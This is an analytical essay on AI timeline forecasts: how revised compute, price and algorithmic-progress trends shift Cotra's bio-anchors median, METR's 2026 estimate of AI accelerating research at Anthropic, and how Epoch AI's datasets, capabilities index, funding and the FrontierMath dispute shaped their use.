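### Hobbhahn's median of 2036

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn changed the trends and the training requirements together. The median moved from about 2052 to about 2036.

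| Input or output | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess (2022) | Basis of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | partly measured |
| Doubling time of price-performance | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | partly measured |
| Model's computation per second, relative to the brain | 10 times | about a third | judgement |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | judgement |
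| Weight on the other four anchors | 70% | 86% | judgement |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | – |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | – |

His range for algorithms starts at Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, without Cotra's upward adjustment. He argued that efficiency was improving faster in transformers than in vision models, and that Cotra had left out the software that helps developers use their chips well, such as compilers and libraries. But Cotra assumed that training runs reach a third of peak speed, so better use of the same chips can gain developers at most a factor of three, which cannot support a lasting trend.

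The change to the model's size was based purely on judgement and had a larger effect. Hobbhahn thought that brains are bigger than they would need to be if people could learn from more data or learn in parallel, so he cut the model's computation by 1.5 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's formula, a smaller model also needs less data, so the training requirement falls about 500-fold.

In a rough calculation that ignores the ceilings, Cotra's trends reach the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2045. Hobbhahn's smaller model brings that date forward by seven years, and his faster algorithms, on their own, by five or six. His new anchor weights mostly remove probability from late in the century. They barely move the median, because the anchors below the medium-horizon one still have 35% of the total weight.

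He withdrew the slower price trend in December 2023. By then, his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2030 or earlier, sooner than the 2032 his most aggressive settings had given for TAI.

### The superforecasters' median of 2090

According to Hadshar, the tournament superforecasters' inputs, which moved the median in the other direction, give a 3% probability that the compute for TAI is affordable by 2030 and 60% by 2100. Their median answers give 20% by 2050. The most aggressive end of their range gives 32% by 2050 and a median date of about 2065, while the most conservative end gives 7% and a median date after 2100.

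| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025, as revised in 2022) | about 7 × 10¹⁷ (H100 with server and network, 2025) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7–2.5 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) | about $700 million (2025) |
| Doubling time of spending | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | about 7 months |
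| Halving time from better algorithms | 1.6 years | 2–3.5 years | about 9 months (image recognition) |

Hadshar compared these forecasts with Epoch's estimates as of 2023 and found that two were already wrong, although the superforecasters had made them only the year before. The price of computation was outside their 90% range, and the largest training run had already cost more than they expected for the end of 2024.

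Hadshar wrote that Cotra's revised price figure would necessarily prove more accurate than the superforecasters', but that claim has not held up well. The cost of a complete H100 system gives almost exactly the superforecasters' number. The tournament asked about the retail price of a bare chip, which gives about twice their number, but even on that basis they were as close as Cotra.

The spending forecast was much less accurate. It started at $35 million in 2024 and doubled every 8.4 years, which puts the largest training run of 2050 at about $300 million. Grok 4 probably cost more than twice that in 2025. Spending also contributed more than any other input to moving the median to 2090, so that date has little value as a forecast.

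With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of affordable TAI by 2070. They would probably not have defended that figure, since their own median probability of TAI by then was 3.75%. They defined TAI by growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, and gave AGI a probability of 13%. Some of the difference between the model's figure and their own TAI forecast must come from doubts about Cotra's training requirements, or about whether a model that developers can afford would soon transform the economy. The tournament had no question about the training requirements.

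### Cotra's move to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. These figures were her overall judgement rather than a new output of the spreadsheet. She gave seven reasons for the earlier date, roughly in order of importance.

The first reason was a lower bar for TAI. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. The second reason followed from the first, since a model that speeds up AI research might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. The need for such efficient learning had been her main reason for expecting long training horizons. She also gave explicit weight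 to the possibility that scaling up language models would suffice, and allowed for investment and automation speeding up research. Two further reasons were that progress in deep learning had not stalled and that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.

The last of her seven reasons, a correction to the 2020 price of computation, was the only one that changed a measured input. Her inputs imply that effective compute grows 2.35× a year after 2025. At that rate, the tenfold correction accounts for 2.7 years, about a quarter of the ten-year shift, and later H100 prices suggest that the correction was too large. A reader of the update pointed out that newer data showed algorithmic efficiency doubling about once a year, but none of her reasons was a new measurement of that rate.

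### Epoch's growth rates in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extends Cotra's forecast by letting AI speed up its own development. Each year's largest training run determines what share of economic tasks AI can perform. As that share rises, companies invest more and AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms, which increases the effective compute of the next run. The model's main output is the year of full automation, when AI could profitably perform every task that people did in 2020.

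In 2025 John Crox updated the model, first replacing its growth rates with Epoch's and then changing its assumption about what AI could already do. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5× a year. Epoch's figures were 4–5× a year for physical compute and 3× for algorithms, or about 12× together.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
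| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

This large increase in growth moved the date by only six years because growth in Davidson's model already speeds up. Going from about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 to the model's original requirement of 10³⁶ would take 28 years at a constant 2.5× a year and ten years at 12×, a difference of about 18 years. In the model, investment and automation had already made up much of that difference.

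The second step moved the date further than all of Epoch's trends. Crox assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that automating all tasks would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them, so Crox's assumption cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. In effect, this was a new estimate of R, which nobody can measure. Crox acknowledged that the percentage was hard to ground in evidence and explored values from 1% to 10%.

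Crox also could not enter the 3× a year for algorithms directly, because Davidson's model calculates software efficiency from research inputs. Each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so he had to raise input growth to 2.4× a year to get 3× (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He chose that rate to match the measured growth in efficiency, without separate evidence that inputs had grown so fast.

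Crox's headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The 2026 scenario had not happened by the start of December 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports 2030 as the result of using Epoch's numbers in Davidson's model, but this omits the second step, without which the date is 2034.

### Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude

Scott Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten reduces the question to a division. Cotra and Davidson, he writes, expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, and it actually grew 10.7×. The distance to AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude, so

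years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

If effective compute grows 3.6× a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, it takes about 22 years to rise from GPT-3's level in 2020 to 10³⁵ FLOP, reaching it in about 2042. At 10.7× a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, it takes about 12 years and gets there in about 2032.

Alexander credits Crox with the comparison, but his numbers differ from Crox's 2.5× and 12×. For the measured rate, Crox used the growth in training compute that Epoch measured directly from completed runs. Alexander multiplied separate trends in spending, prices and the length of training runs to get 3.6× a year for physical compute, then multiplied by 3.0 for algorithms. (He also gives 3.6× for the effective compute that forecasters had expected, but the match is a coincidence.) Separate trends often multiply to less than the total. Crox noticed this problem in Epoch's figures, where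 2.6× for spending and 1.35× for hardware multiply to 3.5×, but compute grew 4.6×.

Crox took the assumed rate from the default settings of Davidson's model alone, whereas Alexander gives a single figure for both Cotra and Davidson. Alexander's figure includes 30% a year for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8× a year for physical compute. Cotra's inputs imply that physical compute grows 5.2× a year up to 2025 and 1.9× a year afterwards, which averages 2.8× a year over roughly the first 13 years.

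The choice of measured rate hardly matters, because growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 11.7 years at 10.7× a year and 11.1 years at 12×. The choice of assumed rate matters much more. At 2.5×, the same growth takes 30 years and ends in 2050, close to Cotra's actual median, while a steady 3.6× would have put her median about ten years earlier. Alexander's division therefore understates how much she expected growth to slow.

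### Whether one input explains the error

Alexander concludes that Cotra was close on spending and prices but badly wrong on algorithms, and that correcting algorithms alone would have brought the forecast very close. His figures support this.

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumed | 3.6× | 22 |
| Measured compute, assumed algorithms | 4.7× | 18 |
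| Assumed compute, measured algorithms | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both measured | 10.7× | 12 |

Other versions of the assumed rates give different answers. The last column below shows the share of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from algorithms.

| Comparison | Physical compute, assumed and measured | Algorithms, assumed and measured | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's figures | 2.8× and 3.6× | 1.3× and 3× | about three-quarters |
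| Davidson's settings and Crox's | 2.0× and 4× | 1.24× and 3× | a little over half |
| Cotra's inputs, 2020–2025 | 5.2× and 5× | 1.26× and 3× | all of it |
| Cotra's inputs after 2025, if recent growth continues | 1.9× and 5× | 1.26× and 3× | just under half |

Alexander is right about the years researchers can already check, since Cotra's path for physical compute was almost exact. But most of the growth in her forecast comes after 2025, when she expected spending growth to slow sharply. If it doesn't, her spending curve will be as far off as her algorithmic one.

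Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's spreadsheet would also do less than Alexander's division suggests, because she capped the total algorithmic gain at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. At 3× a year, algorithmic progress would reach even the highest cap by 2030. Without caps, the corrected rate brings the medium-horizon requirement within reach in about 2032. With a cap of three orders of magnitude, the middle of her range, the date is about 2043, only two years earlier than with her original rate. Correcting this input therefore requires changing both the rate and the cap, and nobody has measured the cap.

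Nostalgebraist had argued that the whole model rested on a different input, the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The measured rates do not support this. If computation had not become any cheaper, growth would fall from 10.7× a year to about 7.2×, and the crossing would take 14 years instead of 12. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was still right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

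A critic on LessWrong replied that Alexander had overlooked the most important change. From 2024, developers improved their models by having them reason at length before answering, and the critic saw this as the kind of new paradigm that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected to overtake Cotra's calculation. Alexander had called the change interesting but too small to explain the error. Epoch's estimate supports him, because it puts the gain from early reasoning at about ten times the training compute. That is one order of magnitude out of twelve, or about a year at the measured rate, but the effect may be larger on tasks that take hours.

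The critic also objected to averaging the anchors at all. Averaging reduces random error only if the underlying method is sound, and the inclusion of a count of nematode brains gave the critic little confidence in the rest of the method. Alexander allows that the anchors may be near a plausible value by luck. Recalculating the trends cannot settle this, because every recalculation assumes some value of R.

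### A disputed rate and a respectable date

The 3× a year for algorithms is only one of several published rates. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, they give these results:

| Algorithmic gain per year | What it represents | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | the core learning algorithm only | 18 | 2038 |
| 1.6× | public recipes and data, in small models | 16 | 2036 |
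| 2.1× | innovations from the LSTM onwards | 14 | 2034 |
| 3× | Epoch's figure | 12 | 2032 |
| 6× | catch-up across many benchmarks | 9 | 2029 |

Cotra made no error about algorithmic progress under its narrowest definition, but her formula requires a broader one, and every estimate that uses a broader definition gives an earlier date than hers. The dispute is about whether her date was several years too late or well over a decade too late.

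Another objection is to Alexander's assumption that a better algorithmic rate would have given Cotra a better forecast, with everything else unchanged. A commenter on LessWrong argued that any bureaucracy can commission a long report full of equations whose author will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy. If Cotra's spreadsheet had shown a median in the early 2030s, she might have looked harder for reasons to favour long horizons or slower spending.

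No direct evidence shows that Cotra chose her inputs to reach an acceptable date. Her forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 was bold for 2020 and brought the date forward. This doesn't refute the objection, because someone steering towards an acceptable date would also let a bold input offset a cautious one. In 2022 she openly acknowledged that a large change of view would make her earlier judgement look worse, and that her friends' short timelines pulled her the other way. The objection cannot be tested, but it weakens the claim that one number ruined an otherwise sound forecast, because an author who can adjust a dozen uncertain inputs may have set the other eleven in light of that one.

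### When AI speeds up AI research

All the constant-rate calculations assume that algorithms improve at the same pace however capable AI becomes, a weakness Davidson's model was meant to fix. The best evidence against this assumption is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

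Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

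If scores on the index rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly multiple, from 10.7× to about 114×. The effect on Alexander's calculation is large. By October 2025, growth of 10.7× a year since GPT-3 would have covered 5.6 of the twelve orders of magnitude. The date for the rest depends on the new pace:

| Pace after October 2025, relative to before | Basis | Twelve orders of magnitude completed |
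|---|---|---|
| 1× | no acceleration | early 2032 |
| 1.1× | METR's lowest alternative analysis | mid-2031 |
| 1.4× | METR's estimate with all developers' models included | early 2030 |
| 1.9× | METR's main estimate | early 2029 |
| 2.9× | METR's highest alternative analysis | around the end of 2027 |

The figures are illustrative, since they apply one company's pace to the whole frontier and assume that this pace will continue. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

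The forecast date also depends on whether the rate of progress has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. A single jump worth one extra year of progress would bring the 2032 date forward by one year, whereas a lasting doubling of the rate would bring it forward by three. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, rule out the single jump.

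Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce such a result. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it. With Alexander's rates, algorithms would have to improve a little over 3 times as fast, which means gaining about 32× a year instead of 3×.

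Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, though neither number is precise. If better models raise the speedup further, progress compounds, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her forecast six years earlier, which used fixed rates, put the median for TAI in the 2050s.

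*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work. However, METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

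The redactions matter a great deal for forecasts that include acceleration. A model like Davidson's needs estimates of how much research labour AI adds, how far experiment compute limits progress, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, so forecasters outside Anthropic still have to guess those inputs.

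## How the datasets came to be used without the anchor model

Most people who use Epoch's data do not need Cotra's model. They want to know how much computing power companies have, what it costs or how quickly models are improving, and the answers are useful however much compute it would take to train transformative AI.

By the time the founders announced Epoch in June 2022, Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had already featured the compute data. One version of Our World in Data's chart *Computation used to train notable AI models* now colours each model by whether its developer reported the compute or Epoch estimated it, so readers can see how much of the trend consists of estimates.

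### Official reports and compute thresholds

Governments also began to draw on Epoch AI's work in 2023. According to Epoch's *2023 Impact Report*, the British government discussed its work in a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Epoch advised the European Commission's research centre and gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. Epoch's impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) lists later mentions by the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency. It also quotes Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who says his colleagues at the AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, use Epoch's material extensively.

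Epoch chose these examples itself, and a citation does not show that the data changed a decision. Its counts of mentions are also weak evidence. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* puts notable mentions in media and reports at more than 200, while the next year's report gives 107 and describes that as double the 2024 figure, so the definition must have changed. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center gives a more specific account. He says his group relied heavily on Epoch's database of GPU clusters to compare Germany's computing capacity with the rest of the world's, and that the group's report informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

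The data are also relevant to rules that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch found that one protein model exceeded the lower threshold, and that the order was unclear about models trained on a mix of biological and other data.

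Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The start of 2027 is close, but undisclosed training runs will make the first projection hard to check. The count may be lower than projected, since Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Such projections can show a regulator the effect of a threshold, but not where to set it. Epoch makes no policy recommendations, though it does point out, for example, that a rule meant to cover only a few developers needs a threshold that rises over time. The EU AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, hired Epoch for technical consultations in 2026.

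### A forecast that takes the trends and leaves the anchors

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, includes a forecast of computing power that makes no use of biological anchors. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, divided the growth of the world's AI computing capacity into two factors:

growth in capacity = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production

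The first factor is Epoch's trend of 1.35× a year. The second is Dean's own estimate of 1.65× a year. He expected suppliers of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double their capacity each year, and divided that by 1.2 because the newer chips are harder to make. Multiplied together, the factors give about 2.25× a year, which takes the world from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean also compared his estimates of what the largest companies owned at the start of 2024 with Epoch's ranges. Those ranges were 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents each for Meta and Microsoft, and 400,000 to 1.4 million each for Google and Amazon.

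The 1.35× figure probably describes yearly growth in the speed of a whole chip, which doubled every 2.3 years in Epoch's 2023 study. Dean applied it to speed per unit of chip area instead, because he counted larger chips as extra production. If past chips became faster partly by becoming larger, the rate is too high for that purpose. However, Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected the main chip of 2027 to be six times as fast as the H100 and 2.4 times as large, which implies a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of area over three years, or about 1.36× a year.

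His forecast has held up so far. He expected a total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch's sales data later showed about 20 million. This comparison covers only the first nine months and does not test the scenario's predictions of what AI would do with the chips.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work, and notes that his work does not presuppose the other predictions in AI 2027. But *Compute Forecast* assumes growth will slow to 1.25× a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines used to make advanced chips.

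Forecasters who estimate when advanced AI will arrive also take inputs from Epoch. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used Epoch's capabilities index to set the recent rate of software progress in a new timelines model. Cotra's former employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also uses the measurements she had asked other people to make. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says its updated analysis of AI timelines has often taken parameter values from Epoch's reports.

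### From model inputs to the whole industry

Epoch's impact reports show how far it has moved from its original spreadsheet.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 13, equivalent to nine full-time | ten new hires | 21 full-time at the start of 2026 |
| Money raised | first grant of $1.96 million | $7 million | $10.3 million in 2025, then a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 |
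| Money spent | – | $3 million | $5 million in 2025 |
| Main additions | parameters, training compute and dataset sizes | 1,200 models, 75 chips and 130 benchmark evaluations | data centres, chip sales, company finances and a capabilities index |

In 2023 Epoch was still doing a good deal of work on the question Cotra had asked. It published its own estimate of training requirements and was developing an economic model based on Davidson's. That work led to GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, released in 2025. By then most of Epoch's output was shorter and more closely tied to data. That year it published 38 short data analyses and 40 newsletter issues, but 14 reports and papers, about 30% fewer than in 2024.

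The newer datasets cover the industry's physical growth. Epoch uses satellite images and building permits to track data centres. For 2026, it planned to prioritise the leading companies over the rest of the field. It has also begun polling people about their use of AI.

Benchmarks were the larger change, because they measure what models can do rather than what went into them. Epoch AI finds that models typically reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so it needed a way to connect old benchmarks with new ones to measure longer trends.

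### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in October 2025, puts many benchmarks on one scale. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its index score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

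Epoch fits all three quantities at once, finding the values that best match all the recorded scores. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link the tests they did take. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, are benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4 on the index), so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

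| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time this takes at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| Time this takes at 6 points a year | 5.8 years | 2.2 years |

Epoch AI's main finding is that the highest score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored about 137, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The best score among non-reasoning models rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 two years later.

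Only the ratio between the rates has much meaning by itself, but METR's measurements help to interpret them. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take humans. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length when the index was launched. By that conversion, a gain of 14 points a year means that task length grows about sevenfold each year, and a gain of 6 points means that it a little more than doubles.

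### How general the acceleration is

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data, compared its predictions with the following six months, and repeated this as they added newer models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall for the index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

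The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The other three measures focus more on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may therefore have sped up less in work that is hard to grade. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

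A single score can also hide uneven abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reworking, gives each model four scores instead of one. It found that the best models had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work by the summer of 2026, while human experts still led in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The result is somewhat unstable, because four of its ten runs settled on a different solution that shifts the dates when models reach human levels by months or years.

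The index is only as reliable as the scores it combines, and developers can tune models for particular tests or publish only their better results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, of which Epoch runs 13 itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 rely on developers' own reports, but most of those are older tests that are too easy for today's best models. For those models, selective reporting is therefore a smaller problem than tuning, which can raise scores no matter who runs the test.

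The index gives forecasters a record of results to compare with the inputs. Cotra did not have such a record in 2020. But the index does not replace R, because nobody knows what score a transformative model would get.

### Why the data outlasted the model

Researchers can correct errors in a dataset without discarding the rest of it. Epoch keeps adding models and revising estimates, and Sevilla and colleagues note that their chart now shows different trends from those in their 2022 paper. Chip counts have changed quickly too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the 15 million figure in January, and Epoch's later figure for the end of 2025 was about 20 million, although the two may not cover exactly the same period. Users could replace one number with the other. A reader who rejects the comparison with the brain cannot fix Cotra's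 forecast as easily.

People who disagree about TAI can also use the same figures. Epoch's founders went in very different directions. Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, and Besiroglu left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to help AI automate work. In Epoch's 2025 survey of its users, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that Epoch was "highly trusted by all camps" in Washington. This is one person's impression, which Epoch chose to publish, but it is plausible because the figures don't commit anyone to a date for TAI.

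People came to use the datasets without the anchor model mainly because none of the series depends on its training-requirements distribution. A data centre has the same capacity whether training TAI takes 10³⁰ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP, so an energy planner or a chip investor can use the capacity figure without an opinion on how much compute TAI requires. Epoch also publishes the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

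The people behind the forecast still have ties to Epoch, however. Epoch became an independent non-profit with its own board in early 2025, and at the start of 2026 Cotra and Davidson held two of the four seats.

### Who pays for the measurements

Epoch depends heavily on one funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in grants and large donations with stated amounts, of which roughly $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving. The October 2026 grant alone accounts for nearly half the total. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, Epoch would have trouble maintaining its datasets at their present size.

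Epoch also does paid work for the companies it measures, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind funded and helped to write the study behind the capabilities index, although *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as an independent product. Epoch looks for full editorial independence when it chooses clients and discloses its larger contracts. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the success of the industry it studies. Its reasoning is that it would then have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

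The most serious dispute about these ties concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024. OpenAI used it that December to demonstrate a new model, o3. Epoch did not publicly disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the benchmark's contributors had not known. Fortune (2025) called the affair a "benchmarking scandal" and said it raised questions about OpenAI's performance claims.

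Epoch AI confirmed in its reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch later admitted that it had told only those who asked, and that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores. It promised to tell all contributors about funding in future, to keep ownership of new benchmarks and to offer AI companies equal access to them.

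The holdout set is a useful remedy, because a large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would be a warning sign. However, it cannot restore confidence in results published before it existed. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The affair also has little bearing on Epoch's estimates of compute and prices, which are based on different evidence.

Errors in FrontierMath's problems probably distorted the scores more. In the first version, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 40% of those in the hardest tier turned out to have errors. The index corrects for this by treating the share of sound problems as the maximum score, so a score of 40% on the easier tiers counts as about 70%. The original scores understated every model's performance.

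### Many citations, few independent sources

The wide use of Epoch's data can make a number look better supported than it is. If Our World in Data, the AI Index and a forecast all give the same growth rate for training compute, they may all have taken it from one database, and an error there would appear in all three. Changes in Epoch's methods also affect others who use its data. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* needed a clause in case Epoch revised the index, which it did in November.

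Epoch in turn depends on what companies disclose. As developers publish less about individual models, Epoch has to infer more of the values in its compute series. The chip data are more reliable because manufacturers and their customers have to report their finances, but Epoch still has to fill gaps with analysts' estimates.

Independent checks are easiest to find for capabilities. METR runs its own tests of how long a task AI can complete, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes its own evaluations. The index now includes METR's results among its 59 benchmarks, so they are no longer an entirely independent check on it. For chips, Dean used figures on server spending from the market research firm Omdia.

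Training compute has the weakest outside check. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that he knew of no other organisation in Epoch's niche.
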